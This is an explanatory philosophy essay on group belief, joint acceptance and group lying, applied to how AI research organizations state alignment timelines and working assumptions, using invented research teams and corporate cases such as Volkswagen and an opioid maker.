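# Group belief, joint acceptance and the stated working assumptions of AI research organizations

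## Belief, acceptance and working assumptions

Group belief is what people ascribe to a committee, company or laboratory when they say it thinks something is true. Joint acceptance is a group's decision to reason or plan from a proposition, whether or not any member believes it. Philosophers have argued since the 1980s over how the two relate, usually with examples such as juries and faculty meetings. The question also matters in artificial intelligence, where research organizations publish goals, expected dates and planning assumptions, and readers have to work out what each of these commits the organization to. Many of the statements concern alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Others concern timelines, estimates of when AI will reach a stated level of capability.

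A hypothetical team of five alignment researchers has a four-year plan for hiring, computing time and experiments that ends with the alignment problem solved. Privately, the five put the chance that four years is enough at 10%, 20%, 40%, 55% and 70%. Philosophers call such numbers credences, meaning degrees of belief between 0 and 1. All five are honest and understand the plan. What does the team, as a group, believe about whether four years is enough?

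### Counting heads

The philosopher Anthony Quinton held in 1975 that talk of what a group believes is an indirect way of talking about its members. This suggests the summative account, which Gilbert and Pilchman describe in *Belief, Acceptance, and What Happens in Groups*, and on which a group believes a proposition if and only if all or most of its members believe it. The account gives an odd result for the invented team. If believing something means holding it more likely than not, two members believe that four years is enough and three believe that it is not, so the team believes that its own plan rests on a falsehood. If believing requires a credence of 90%, one member believes that four years is too short and nobody believes that it is enough, so the team has no view. In both cases the account leaves out the plan, which is the one thing all five members agreed on.

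Suppose three members of a committee expect a piece of work to take two years, three expect it to take eight, and the six compromise on five for the official schedule. People will then say that the committee thinks the work will take five years, though no member believes that. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* gives a political example in which politicians, under pressure from constituents, vote for an abortion ban that none of them personally supports, and observers then ascribe to the group a belief that no one in it holds.

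Requiring that the members know of one another's beliefs does not help either. In another case from the same article, a company's dress-code committee and its telephone committee happen to have the same members, all of whom think spandex is unsuitable for the office and know that the others think so too. The dress-code committee can believe that spandex is unsuitable while the telephone committee has no such belief. Gilbert, who came up with most of these examples, bases group belief on joint commitment instead of the number of members who hold the belief. People make a joint commitment together, and none of them can cancel it alone.

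A defender of the summative account can still fairly reply to the compromise case that the committee does not believe the five-year figure and has only adopted it for the schedule. That may well be right, but the reply then needs an explanation of how adopting a proposition differs from believing it.

### Acceptance

The usual word for it is acceptance, in the sense the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen gave the term in a 1989 article and then in *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992). For Cohen, to believe a proposition is to be disposed to feel that it is true when the question comes up. To accept it is to have a policy of using it as a premise when deciding what to do or think in some context, whether or not one feels it is true. In his example, a lawyer accepts for professional purposes that a client is not guilty but does not believe it.

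The part about feelings has held up poorly. Gilbert and Pilchman cite Leslie Stevenson's counterexample that a bereaved person can feel that a dead spouse is in the house without believing it. But the distinction between belief and acceptance does not depend on feelings. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, define belief as the attitude people have when they regard something as true, and a lawyer can adopt a premise without regarding it as true.

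In *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, Bratman (1992) tied acceptance to planning. In his best-known case, which Paglieri quotes at length in *Acceptance as Conditional Disposition*, someone about to start a large building project must decide whether she can afford to do it all at once. Each subcontractor can give her only a price range. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the carpenter quotes $40,000 to $60,000 and the plumber $20,000 to $30,000. She assumes that both will charge the most they quoted, and checks whether she has $90,000 in the bank. If a friend offered her a bet on the final bill, with the closer guess winning, she would guess lower, perhaps $75,000. She accepts for planning purposes that the bill will be $90,000, but believes it will probably be less.

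One difference between belief and acceptance is what they respond to. Helton reports a widely held view that a mental state which does not respond appropriately to evidence is not a belief, but something more like pretence or a thought one merely entertains. Acceptance can also respond to other considerations. The builder assumes that every price will hit its ceiling because she does not want to overdraw her account, although she has no evidence that the prices will go that high.

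People can also choose what they accept, but they cannot, at least directly, choose what they believe. The five researchers could adopt their premise by a vote, and the member who gave 10% would still give 10% afterwards. There are limits to what people can choose to accept, however. Lennertz (2022), in *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance*, says that in most situations he can imagine that gravity does not apply to him but cannot accept it, because accepting something brings a willingness to act on it.

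Acceptance can vary with context, whereas a belief stays with a person from one situation to the next. The builder assumes the $90,000 figure when working out what she can afford, but not when placing a bet. In Bratman's second example, a close friend is charged with a serious crime and insists he is innocent. One might assume his innocence when drawing up a guest list but not when serving on the jury. Bratman adds that a person's beliefs ought to fit together into one picture, but premises accepted for different purposes need not.

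Philosophers dispute whether acceptance, like credence, comes in degrees. Credence runs from 0 to 1, but Cohen held that acceptance is all or nothing, since a person either adopts the policy of using a premise or does not. Lennertz disagrees, arguing that a person can take a proposition as likely to a particular degree, and reason and act on that. This seems right, and it means the invented team could have taken 40% as their planning figure and split the budget between a four-year programme and a fallback. The flat assumption was one option among several, and the case for it is mostly convenience. *Reasoning simplifying attitudes* offers some support for that case, arguing that belief and acceptance can simplify reasoning and that credences do not.

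Some writers use "acceptance" more broadly than Cohen and Bratman do. Shah and Velleman apply it to every attitude of regarding something as true, including belief, and *The concept of acceptance* (2009) applies it to whatever state a sincere flat assertion expresses. The narrower sense is the one that suits plans. In that sense, a working assumption is a proposition that someone accepts for the purposes of a plan and keeps open to revision.

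### Does anyone need the extra attitude?

Paglieri thinks the builder's budget can be explained without saying she accepts that costs will reach the top price. The builder believes that price is unlikely but possible, and she badly wants to avoid financial trouble. This explanation is hard to fault for one careful person, but it looks weaker for five people with different credences, who need a single figure for a shared plan and have no shared belief to take it from. Paglieri mentions that the same explanation applies to cases of social cooperation, but does not work through an example.

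His rewriting is still a good habit, because it brings out the reason behind a premise, and the reasons vary widely. Bratman sorted them into five kinds: simplifying one's reasoning, errors that are worse in one direction than the other, the needs of cooperation, special ties to other people, and preconditions for planning anything. The builder is an example of the second kind. For the last kind, Bratman describes a soldier in a war zone who writes in a morning letter that he doubts he will live through the day, and then plans his tour of the battlefield on the assumption that he will be there to carry it out, because he could not plan it otherwise.

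The builder assumes something more pessimistic than she believes, while the soldier assumes something more optimistic than he believes. Knowing only that a planner assumes something is therefore not enough to tell how likely the planner thinks it is, or even whether the assumption is more optimistic or more pessimistic than the planner's real estimate. Observing the planner's behavior does not settle this either because, as Shah and Velleman observe, assuming something and believing it both dispose a person to behave as if it were true.

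### One sentence, five uses

Business forecasters face a practical version of the same problem. OTexts' *Forecasting, planning and goals*, a chapter of a forecasting textbook, defines a forecast as a prediction that is as accurate as the available information allows, a goal as what one would like to happen, and planning as working out which actions would make the forecast match the goal. It warns that businesses often confuse the three. O'Reilly's *The Value of a Good Forecasting Process* describes how this happens in meetings, where people with conflicting incentives negotiate a number that can be a political compromise rather than the best use of what they know.

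The grammar of a sentence often doesn't show whether it is a forecast, an intention or a promise. In *How To Do Things with Words*, the philosopher J. L. Austin imagines asking someone who has said "I shall be there" whether that was a promise. The speaker might say yes, or no, he only intends to come, or no, but knowing his own weaknesses, he foresees that he probably will. Adding "probably" marks the sentence as a forecast, "definitely" as an intention and "without fail" as a promise. Titles, tone and circumstances also settle the question. "We will do this by 2028" is the same sort of sentence with a date attached, and an organization can use it in at least five ways.

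| Use | Where the sentence might occur | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | An answer to "When do you expect it?" | 2028 passes without the result. If the speaker gave a probability, one miss proves little, and the test is how often such forecasts come true over many cases. |
| Goal | A recruiting page | The organization falls short, or never seriously tries. A low chance of success is no defect in itself. |
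| Plan | The heading of a schedule of tasks | The steps would not produce the result even if everyone completed them, or the staff cannot carry them out. |
| Promise | A contract with a funder | The organization does not deliver, and the funder has not released it. |
| Working assumption | The first line of a budget | The premise leads to worse decisions than another available premise would have, or the planners keep it after they have good reason to drop it. |

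The last row differs most from the others because a working assumption can be false and still be useful. If the builder's final bill comes to $75,000, her assumption was wrong by $15,000, but she has no reason to regret it, whereas a forecaster who had predicted $90,000 would have to admit an error.

Sincerity is another separate test. *How to Do Things with Language* reprints a passage in which Austin says that a person who promises without intending to keep his word has still promised. He has acted in bad faith, but his words "I promise" were not a false statement. A forecast, by contrast, is true or false regardless of the forecaster's sincerity.

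### Planning around an unknown

No laboratory knows how difficult alignment is. Today's methods may work on much more capable systems with modest fixes, or they may fail in ways that nobody can observe until such systems exist. A laboratory's preferences do not affect which is true. Yet it has to decide this year how many people to hire, which lines of research to fund and how much computing time to set aside, and each decision needs some premise about how hard the problem is.

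Both of Bratman's patterns occur in AI research organizations. A group choosing research projects is in a position similar to the soldier's. No choice of projects will solve a problem that is beyond anyone's reach in the time available, so the group may reasonably plan for the cases in which its work could succeed. Colleagues deciding whether to release a model are closer to the builder. Wrongly trusting an unsafe system may do far more harm than wrongly delaying a safe one, so they may reasonably assume that alignment remains unsolved. One organization can work from both premises without confusion, even though it could not consistently believe both, provided that everyone remembers which premise belongs to which decision.

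The longer a group plans around an assumption, the harder it is to remember that it is only an assumption. Bratman (1999) describes how people with limited time, who need to coordinate with others and with their own later selves, settle part of a plan early and fill in the rest as they go. Options that conflict with the settled part then never come up for discussion. Once the five researchers have fixed on four years, proposals that would pay off only in year nine stop reaching the agenda. The premise has begun to guide the group's decisions much as a shared belief would, and the member at 10% may be the only one who still notices that it is an assumption.

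Several kinds of evidence bear on what such a team has committed itself to and whether its premise later becomes a belief. Philosophical argument can distinguish the possible attitudes, and formal results show what happens when a group votes on connected questions. Company documents preserve the exact wording of a goal or assumption, and securities law attaches consequences to some wordings but not others. Evidence on how assumptions become beliefs comes from case histories of engineering organizations, experiments, studies of texts, and the testimony of staff who disagreed. Economic and historical records bear on whether publishing a date for an event changes when it happens.

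## Whether a research team can believe or only accept

The five researchers with the four-year plan disagree about whether four years is enough, but they can still write "we think alignment can be solved in four years" at the top of a funding proposal. Margaret Gilbert has argued since the 1980s that such a sentence can report a genuine group belief, even if no member shares it. Her critics, known as rejectionists, mostly agree that she has described something real, but they think groups can only accept propositions, not believe them. The two sides test their accounts on cases, many of them invented, by asking what an ordinary speaker would say the group believes, but they have found it hard to agree about these cases.

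### How a joint commitment forms

Gilbert starts from the commitment one person makes by deciding something. In an example from Gilbert and Pilchman, Jake decides to go to the store. Other things being equal, he now ought to go, though he can release himself at any moment by changing his mind. A joint commitment forms once everyone involved has openly expressed readiness to commit all of them together. Unless they had an earlier understanding to the contrary, it takes all of them to cancel it.

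A short conversation can be enough to form a group belief. In one of Gilbert's cases, which Townsend (2015) quotes in *Joint Commitment and Collective Belief*, Roz thinks that no country is ever justified in taking up arms against another. Mark forcefully asserts that a defensive war is justifiable. Roz would rather not argue, so she says, "Yes, indeed." Gilbert thinks that either of them could now properly say "We believe that a defensive war is justifiable", even if Mark believed the opposite of what he said.

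Roz and Mark have committed themselves to believing this "as a body". Roughly, when they speak and act as members of the pair, they must do so as a single person with that belief would. Gilbert called this the "joint acceptance" model in her 1987 article *Modelling collective belief*. The name was unfortunate because her critics object that she has described only acceptance, not belief.

On this account the members also owe it to each other not to contradict the team's view when they speak for the team. The researcher who gave 10% can tell a visitor, "Personally, I doubt it." But if she presents the team's plan to a funder and says flatly that four years is too short, her four colleagues have the standing to rebuke her, which a stranger in the audience would not have, though they may be wiser to let it go. Gilbert counts this in favor of her account over the summative one, because five people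 who merely happen to share an opinion do not wrong each other by dropping it.

How much a collective belief restricts a group's members depends on what the belief is about. A collective belief in the big bang restricts little except what members say, while a collective belief that smoking is bad also gives them a reason not to smoke. The assumption of a four-year horizon is like the belief about smoking, because it affects whom the team hires and which experiments it starts.

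No member has to believe the proposition personally, before or after the group accepts it. But Gilbert and Pilchman think it plausible that a member who had no view beforehand will come to hold the group's view after undertaking to express it. They give no data for this. If they are right, a person could join a laboratory with no opinion about its dates, repeat them in meetings for a year, and end up sincerely expecting them.

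### Who settles the view

In the basic case everyone takes part, which is not how organizations usually work. Gilbert allows for a prior commitment to believe as a body whatever a leader says in the right setting, so that members can have a commitment to a view they have never heard. Raimo Tuomela built his 1992 account around this kind of division. His operative members are those with the authority to settle the group's view on some matter. They jointly accept the view while acting in their official positions, and the other members tacitly go along, or at least ought to. A new hire who has not read the plan is a non-operative member, and on Tuomela's account the plan's premises are still her group's view. (He later treated such attitudes as things that members attribute to the group, without causal power of their own, which Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Social Ontology* finds unstable.)

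Operative status depends on the group's rules, and a person can be prominent without having it. Broncano-Berrocal, in *Pluralistic Summativism about Group Belief*, adapts a case about a supreme court whose chief justice assigns its opinions. Chief Justice Roberts gives a case to Justice Kagan. Justice Scalia, who has no power to assign anything, gives the same case to Justice Thomas. Kagan and Thomas both publish, but only Kagan's text is an opinion of the court. By the same reasoning, a famous researcher who mentions a date at a conference does not settle her laboratory's view of it unless the laboratory gave her that job. Outsiders often cannot tell whether it did.

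### Wray's argument

Rejectionists object that all this agreeing and authorizing is the wrong kind of process to produce a belief. Wray (2001), in *Collective belief and acceptance*, bases the objection on goals. His argument can be set out as three premises and a conclusion:

1. A group adopts a view as a means to realizing its goals.
2. Nobody comes to believe something, in the proper sense, as a means to realizing a goal.
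3. If someone adopts a view as a means to realizing a goal, the attitude is acceptance.
4. So the views of groups are acceptances and not beliefs.

Wray adds that if we call these views beliefs, groups will look irrational because they will seem to change their minds for irrelevant reasons. An example from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey illustrates this. No member of a philosophy department thinks that Jane is the most qualified candidate for a job, but they all agree to put her forward as the most qualified because the administration is most likely to approve her. Suppose the administration's preferences then change and the department switches to someone else. The switch would look irrational if the department had believed that Jane was the most qualified, since nothing about her had changed, but it is an ordinary tactical decision if the department had only accepted that she was.

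The first premise is true of Jane's department but not of every group. In one of Gilbert's examples, six strangers are sitting in a train compartment when one says that it is far too stuffy, and the others murmur agreement. They now have a collective view, but it is hard to name a goal it serves. Simion, Carter and Kelp (2022), in *On Behalf of Knowledge-First Collective Epistemology*, use Edwin Hutchins's study of a ship's crew bringing a vessel into port to argue that the crew can know how fast the ship is moving even if each sailor is busy with one small task and none has considered the question. The crew didn't adopt that view for a purpose, since nobody adopted it. A skeptic could answer that until somebody reads off the speed, the ship contains the information but no one knows it. The train case is harder to dismiss this way because the passengers voiced their agreement.

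Gilbert also answers the first premise with an example. Three allied states have been bombing a country, and each now wants to stop for private reasons. Their delegates discuss only whether the bombing is likely to work, and conclude that, given the people they are up against, it isn't. Gilbert says that the alliance gave up its old belief for a reason about the facts, and that the delegates' private motives were merely causes. The example shows that a group's official reasons can be evidence. It is less clear that the evidence changed the alliance's belief, because if this argument had failed, three delegates who all wanted to stop would probably have found another.

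The second premise assumes that people can't believe at will. Some philosophers hold that practical benefits can be good reasons for belief, and Broncano-Berrocal points out that a defender of Gilbert could use this against the rejectionists. This reply doesn't help much, since even a million-dollar prize for believing in the four-year date would not make the researcher who gives that date a 10% chance believe in it.

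Gilbert, by contrast, grants that belief cannot be willed and argues that groups cannot directly will their collective beliefs either. In her example, a couple, Fran and Trudy, agree that they need to believe that their future is bright. That agreement alone does not give them the collective belief. One of them still has to say "Our future is indeed bright!" and the other has to concur, and they might be interrupted or lose interest first. Raul Hakli replied in 2006 that the extra step takes nothing special. Hakli seems to have the better argument, because Fran and Trudy can simply take that step in a few seconds, while a single person who resolves to believe something has no such step to take.

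Hakli also argued that beliefs typically form automatically, while groups have to deliberate. Simion and colleagues reply that people often reach beliefs by deliberating, for instance by careful inference or by weighing up a witness. That is a good answer to Hakli, but it does not address Wray's argument. A department that spends a week working out which candidate the administration will approve is deliberating, but unlike a jury deciding whether the accused did it, the department is not deliberating about whether the view it adopts is true.

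Gilbert and Pilchman reject the third premise, which is in effect that whatever is not belief must be acceptance. They argue that to accept something is to will it, and that nobody can accept something for someone else without authorization. So if a group accepts a view, the group itself must have willed it. But the six strangers on the train became a group only by agreeing that it was stuffy, so there was no group beforehand to will that view. Their collective view is therefore not acceptance, and it may not be belief as philosophers define it for individuals. Gilbert and Pilchman suggest that the question is badly posed, because both definitions come from the study of individuals.

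This works for the train, but a laboratory already exists and has decision procedures when it picks a planning date. Gilbert and Pilchman allow that an established group can form a will of its own, as when a demoralized faculty resolves that it needs to believe it is one of the best departments in the world. A leadership vote to plan on four years is at least as clear a case. In *Belief and acceptance as features of groups* (2002), Gilbert notes that another group phenomenon deserves the name "collective acceptance" better than collective belief does. So she need not call an openly declared planning premise a belief. Wray's conclusion is too broad to cover all group views, but it fits a premise that a team chose because it had to plan on something.

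### What question the meeting answered

Townsend thinks the rejectionists have found a real but repairable fault in Gilbert's account, which concerns what the members commit themselves to. For Gilbert, they commit to believing something as a body. This is an action, and they could have many kinds of reasons for it. The members of a tobacco company might jointly commit to believing that smoking does not cause cancer because the belief would be good for business, without ever considering whether it was true. Townsend finds it strange to say that the company then believes it.

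Townsend bases his revised account on the work of the philosopher Pamela Hieronymi, who holds that people come to believe something simply by settling for themselves whether it is true. They are then answerable for the belief, meaning they can be asked for reasons that bear on its truth. Townsend proposes that people collectively believe a proposition if and only if they are jointly committed to it *as true*. In his view, the allied delegates meet this condition because they were discussing whether bombing would work. Roz and Mark probably don't, and he accepts that his account therefore contradicts what many people would say about them.

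It matters which question the five researchers were answering. "Is four years enough?" and "Is four years a good figure to plan on?" can come up in the same meeting, and the minutes may record the same words for either. If the five answered the first question by averaging their credences, they would get 39% and answer "probably not". They could still answer yes to the second without contradicting themselves.

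Challenging the date can show which question a team settled. A team that replies "The pilot results came in faster than we expected" is defending the date as true, while one that replies "The grant runs for four years" is defending it as a premise. Townsend leaves open what it takes for a group to settle a question, and whether a group can settle it differently from how its members have settled it privately. His account is still a sketch because the compromise cases depend on this.

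### Belief without joint acceptance

Lackey, by contrast, holds that groups believe but denies that they do so by joint acceptance. If joint acceptance were enough, a group could believe at will, just by agreeing to, and she thinks no account of belief should allow this. She also argues from the fact that groups can lie. *Believing is said of groups in many ways* (2021) describes four requirements she sets for any account of group belief, three of them connected with the objection that Wray, Hakli and others had raised against Gilbert. Her own account requires that a significant percentage of the operative members believe the proposition and that their combined grounds for believing it not be substantively incoherent.

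The second condition comes from another hiring case. An English department agrees that Sarah Peters is the best candidate. Half the members think so because she is highly qualified. The other half want to sabotage the department, and they think she is "best" because she is highly unqualified and would do the most damage. Lackey denies that the department believes Peters is the best. Broncano-Berrocal replies with three students who measure the angles of a triangle. One gets 60 degrees for each angle, one misreads them all as 61, and one has a faulty protractor and gets 62. All three conclude that the angles are equal and hence that the triangle is equilateral. Their grounds conflict, yet it would be odd to say that the three of them don't believe it.

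Haixin Dang has similarly argued that scientific collaborators can put forward a claim together without agreeing on why it is justified, and that a variety of reasons can be a strength. Suppose all five researchers became confident in the four-year date, three because they expected current methods to keep working and two because they expected those methods to fail early and force a switch to better ones. Lackey's second condition seems to imply that the team has no belief about the date. On Dang's view, the five could still have good grounds for jointly asserting the date, which seems closer to how research teams work.

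Broncano-Berrocal draws a more general lesson from these pairs of cases. Small changes in the details move people's intuitions, so the intuitions cannot decide between the theories alone. He prefers to say that groups have at least three kinds of belief:

- A *dominant* belief is one that a significant percentage of all the members hold.
- An *operative* belief is one that a significant percentage of the operative members hold.
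- An *authorized* belief is one held by enough of the people whose opinions carry the weight to fix the group's position, and this may be a single person.

He imagines two people arguing over whether Facebook believes that remote work is less efficient. One means Mark Zuckerberg and the other means most of the directors and major shareholders, so both can be right.

The same could happen in an imaginary laboratory of 200 people. Most of the staff think four years is too short, and so do four of the six members of the leadership committee, but the chief executive, who has the final say, thinks it is enough. The laboratory then has a dominant belief (the staff's) and an operative belief (the committee's) that four years is too short, and an authorized belief that it is enough. Each would need different evidence. A staff survey would reveal the dominant belief, and candid interviews with the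 committee would reveal the operative one. Identifying the authorized belief would require knowing the laboratory's rules and what the chief executive really thinks.

All three kinds require that somebody in the group believes the proposition. Jane's department therefore does not believe that she is the most qualified, and a committee that splits the difference between two and eight years does not believe that the work will take five. Broncano-Berrocal knowingly gives up Gilbert's verdict on such cases so that group beliefs behave like ordinary ones. Shokri looks for a middle way, on which a group believes something if and only if a sufficient majority of its members believe that it is so *given some considerations of the group's*, and believe that most of the others think so too. A researcher who expects the work to take ten years might agree that four years is enough given the team's assumptions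 about funding and progress. If that counts as believing the four-year estimate, believing differs very little from accepting a premise.

### Teams, laboratories and whole sciences

It is also unclear how large a group can be and still have a view of its own. Wray thinks research teams can have collective views, because their members divide up the work and depend on each other for the result, but whole scientific communities cannot. Gilbert and James Weatherall think communities can have collective beliefs too, and string theorists are one of the examples in this debate. Gaboardi (2025), in *Collective Beliefs and the Nature of Scientific Knowledge*, describes the consequences Gilbert sees for science. Researchers who contradict the community's view risk anything from mild reproach to ostracism, and they value their membership, so some keep upholding a view they have privately given up. New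 ideas then emerge late or not at all.

Gaboardi thinks this makes collective belief look worse than it is. He uses the historian Thomas Kuhn's point that scientists who take a framework for granted can study small problems in great depth, and that this detailed work eventually turns up results the framework can't explain. *Paradigm Shifts and Group Belief Change* (2024) disputes the role of commitment more directly, arguing that the weight of the evidence is the main constraint on how a scientific group should revise its beliefs. The conflict may be smaller than it seems, since people can owe each other loyalty to a view that the evidence gives them reason to drop.

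Gilbert's account has a more basic difficulty with large groups. It requires members to express their readiness openly, and she explains openness in terms of common knowledge. Something is usually defined as common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Five people around a table can easily meet this condition, but the members of a discipline, who read different papers and go to different conferences, hardly can. Even a small group can fail to meet it if people keep quiet. Broncano-Berrocal imagines a board whose members all find the chief executive obnoxious, while each supposes that the others think him nice. The staff of a laboratory could similarly all doubt a date while each assumes that the rest are confident about it. Saying that a large community makes its commitments implicitly would not help much, because an implicit joint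 commitment is hard to tell apart from a lot of people agreeing.

Alexander Bird's account of group knowledge does not require common knowledge. In a case that Simion and colleagues discuss, a scientist publishes a discovery in a minor journal, and within a few years everyone who knew of it has died or forgotten. Bird holds that the scientific community knew the result all along, because anyone who needed it could look it up. Simion and colleagues object that his account makes it too easy to belong to a group that believes something, since even the person who delivers the scientists' mail would seem to count. The objection is fair, but records matter in a laboratory. If a memo in the archive explains that the four-year date was a compromise, the laboratory can recover that fact after everyone involved has left.

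Most of these cases are invented, but Hanne Andersen's *Joint Acceptance and Scientific Change* (2010) follows an actual group of scientists, who jointly accepted a new claim and later jointly accepted that they had to revise claims they had accepted before. Andersen found that the group accepted an overall conceptual structure together, while specialists in different areas each held detailed parts of it. She calls this a heterogeneous conceptual consensus and argues that it can work against change. This could happen in an alignment team. One member may know how quickly computing costs are falling and another how well current methods of supervising models work, and a four-year date may depend on both. If the second member finds a problem, she cannot rework the date alone, and the first may not see why it should change. Andersen's scientists did eventually revise their claims, so such a consensus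 can change, but one case cannot show how often it does or how long it usually takes.

### Telling a believed horizon from an accepted one

An outsider can check a laboratory's planning horizon against the four marks that distinguish belief from acceptance. The table uses the example of a laboratory that plans on solving alignment in four years.

| Mark of belief | Facts suggesting that the laboratory believes the horizon | Facts suggesting that it only accepts it |
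|---|---|---|
| Answers to evidence | The date moves when research results come in, and stays put when only the budget cycle changes. | The date follows the length of the grant. |
| Not chosen | The minutes record an argument about how long the work will take. | The minutes record a choice between convenient dates, or a compromise. |
| Same in every context | The hiring plan, the internal forecasts and the leaders' private bets all use four years. | The research plan uses four years, and the people planning for failure use ten. |
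| Fits with other beliefs | Estimates for the separate parts of the work add up to about four years. | The estimates add up to seven years, and nobody thinks the plan needs correcting. |

If a team changes its planning date in response to research results, that proves little by itself about whether the team believed the date, because a well-run team also revises its working assumptions when it learns something. A change made for convenience is more informative. Suppose a funder extends a grant from four years to six at the same yearly rate, and no news about alignment arrives that month. If the laboratory then moves its planning date to six years, it had accepted the old date without believing it.

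Using one date everywhere is weak evidence of belief too, since managers may impose a single figure to keep departments coordinated. Decisions that would go badly for the people making them if the date were wrong are better evidence. A fallback budget is ambiguous for another reason. Someone who is 70% confident in a four-year timeline may well believe it and still sensibly keep some money back in case it is wrong.

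Most of the evidence suggests that the five researchers only accept the date, since three of them would bet against it. But if they adopted the plan together, then on Gilbert's account they still owe it to each other to work from the four-year figure. So an organization can be seriously committed to a date it does not expect to meet.

The table does not cover the case in which the grant grows to six years, two important experiments fail, and the team's date is still four years. If neither money nor evidence changes the date, it has become an entrenched assumption. It is not functioning as a belief, and it is no longer a working assumption because the team has stopped treating it as open to revision.

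## When an organization asserts something and when it lies

If the laboratory that plans on four years publishes the date, and a reader later learns that most of its staff never believed it, the reader may say that the laboratory lied. This is harder to establish for an organization than for a person, because it requires showing that the laboratory itself made the statement and that the laboratory, not just some of its staff, thought otherwise. Jennifer Lackey proposed conditions for both in *The Epistemology of Groups* (2021), and much of the recent debate about group lies consists of replies to her.

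### Speaking for a group

Lackey holds that a group can assert something in two ways. Its members can coordinate their actions to convey a message, as when two scientists write a paper or demonstrators chant a slogan, or a spokesperson with authority over the subject can convey it for them. The spokesperson need not belong to the group. For example, an outside lawyer can state a company's legal position, and Ball, in *Critical Notice*, agrees with Lackey that the company has then asserted something that none of its members has asserted.

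Lackey also distinguishes rogue spokespersons, who had no authority to speak, from bad ones, who had it and used it badly. A laboratory can disavow a rogue spokesperson's statement because it was never the laboratory's own, but it has to retract a bad spokesperson's statement because it was. Marsili points out in *Group Assertions and Group Lies* that a spokesperson's authority can depend on more than the subject matter. A company may let its lawyer speak freely only if she doesn't contradict its earlier statements, or only at weekends, when the usual legal team is off.

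Marsili mainly objects that Lackey treats whatever a group intends to convey as an assertion. He imagines an e-cigarette company that discovers its battery can explode. The board hides the problem and tells the marketing division to claim only that the smoke is safe, which is true. The board wants customers to conclude that the device is safe, but the company never says so in its advertisements. Marsili thinks the company has misled its customers without lying to them. Lackey's account also treats advice as assertion. If a company advises customers on a label to use its conditioner with its shampoo, knowing that this brings no benefit, it misleads them but asserts nothing about how well the products work together.

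On his account, a spokesperson asserts something for a group when she says it explicitly, presents it as true and takes responsibility for its truth on the group's behalf, with the authority to do so. The group must then give reasons if someone challenges the statement, and it can expect criticism if the statement is false. By this test, a laboratory that writes "We assume for planning purposes that alignment will take four years" asserts that it is making an assumption, and doesn't have to give evidence for the figure. If an editor shortens the sentence to "Alignment will take four years", the laboratory asserts the figure itself and has to support it with evidence.

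A drawback of the distinction is that a company whose lawyers check every sentence will seldom lie in this sense, however much it misleads people. Marsili accepts that the e-cigarette company is guilty of deception and of endangering its customers, so "we never said that" is a weak defense.

### Lackey's conditions and their critics

Hormio (2022), in *Group Lies and the Narrative Constraint*, quotes Lackey's definition of a group lie, on which a group lies to someone if and only if it states something to them, believes it is false, and intends to be deceptive about whether it is true. Being deceptive means actively concealing information, not just withholding it.

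Marsili argues that an organization can lie without intending to deceive. Volkswagen fitted its cars with a device that cheated emissions tests, and he imagines that everyone has since seen proof that the directors commissioned it. In this scenario, a legal technicality protects the directors as long as the company denies that they knew, so the company denies it. It expects nobody to believe the denial, but it is still lying. Lackey has said of similar cases that the speaker conceals the evidence a confession would have provided. Marsili replies that nobody can conceal a confession that was never made, and he seems to be right.

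Marsili also thinks the belief condition is too strict, because groups are often unsure. In another of his cases, the US National Security Council concludes before the invasion of Iraq that the country probably has no weapons of mass destruction, though it can't rule them out, and then announces that Iraq has them. The council doesn't fully believe that its announcement is false, but most people would call it a lie. Marsili therefore asks instead whether the group is more confident that the statement is false than true.

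Whether a group's assertion is sincere can depend on how its members' opinions are combined. If the five researchers' credence as a group is their average of 39%, a flat announcement that they will solve alignment in four years would be insincere. But if the member at 70% leads the team and her opinion settles its view, the same announcement is sincere. Marsili leaves open how to combine the opinions of members who disagree.

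Ball objects that Lackey's definition of lying does not require the statement to be false. Suppose a laboratory says its model cannot write working malware but privately believes that it can, and the model in fact cannot. Lackey would say the laboratory lied, while Ball would say it tried to lie and failed. Ball grants that it was dishonest either way, so the disagreement matters little when deciding whether to trust the laboratory.

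An organization can also say things without caring whether they are true. Philosophers call this bullshit, following Harry Frankfurt, and Lackey extends the term to groups. In an example Marsili adapts from her, BP's managers answer criticism after an oil spill by agreeing to say that the chemicals used in the clean-up are safe, though they have no idea whether this is true and never try to find out. This differs from lying because the managers have no opinion about the chemicals' safety that their statement could contradict.

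Dates are easy to bullshit about, because a company can pick one that sounds right to investors before anybody has tried to estimate how long the work will take. An investigator could show that a laboratory lied about a date by finding an internal estimate that contradicts it, or that the date was bullshit by searching for estimates and finding none.

### When the members disagree

Hormio discusses organizations whose experts and leaders disagree. In 2019 the new head of the US Environmental Protection Agency said that climate change was not the top environmental crisis, although the agency's scientists had been writing otherwise for years. He had the authority to speak for the agency, and he may have believed what he said.

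Hormio proposes two requirements for an honest statement by an organization that claims expertise. The statement must not conflict with what the organization has said before, what it knows, or what the relevant subgroup believes, unless the organization gives a coherent reason for the change. The organization must also have formed its position in good faith, from the best evidence it could get. The agency had no new evidence that climate change had become less serious, so Hormio calls the agency's statement a lie, regardless of what its head believed.

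In a second case, a fossil fuel company's own scientists confirm climate science in an internal report, but the company then advertises that the science is poorly understood. The directors sincerely reject the report on ideological grounds. Hormio argues that the scientists are the operative members on whether the science is reliable, and the directors only on what the company should do about it. The company therefore believes what its scientists reported, and the advertisement is a lie.

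Assigning operative members question by question is an improvement, and it suits AI companies, where a safety team may estimate a risk that executives then describe to the public. Calling the advertisement a lie is less convincing, because everyone who approved it thought it was true. Hormio locates the deception in the mismatch between what the company knows and what it says, but that mismatch can exist without an intention to deceive. It would be safer to say the company spoke dishonestly. The requirements also leave room for honest disagreement, since executives who reject a safety team's estimate can explain publicly what they think is wrong with it.

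In *On Group Lies and Lying to Oneself*, Hyska (2023) describes a case in which a reporter asks a drug company's spokesperson whether the company's opioid is safe if someone crushes the pill's coating. She guesses that the company believes it is and says yes. The directors have seen confidential tests showing that crushed pills are dangerous, but they don't know that she is being asked. The company has therefore said something it believes to be false. But nobody on the board intended to deceive anyone, so on many accounts of group intention, the company has not lied.

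That verdict is reasonable if the ignorance was accidental. But Hyska adds an executive who deliberately kept the spokesperson and the board uninformed so that nobody could accuse the company of intending to deceive. The verdict stays the same, so the company avoids the charge of lying. Lackey could say that a group can intend something hardly any member is aware of. But she allows a group to act independently of its members only where one person can authorize another to act for them. That condition covers speaking but not intending, because nobody can intend something on another person's behalf.

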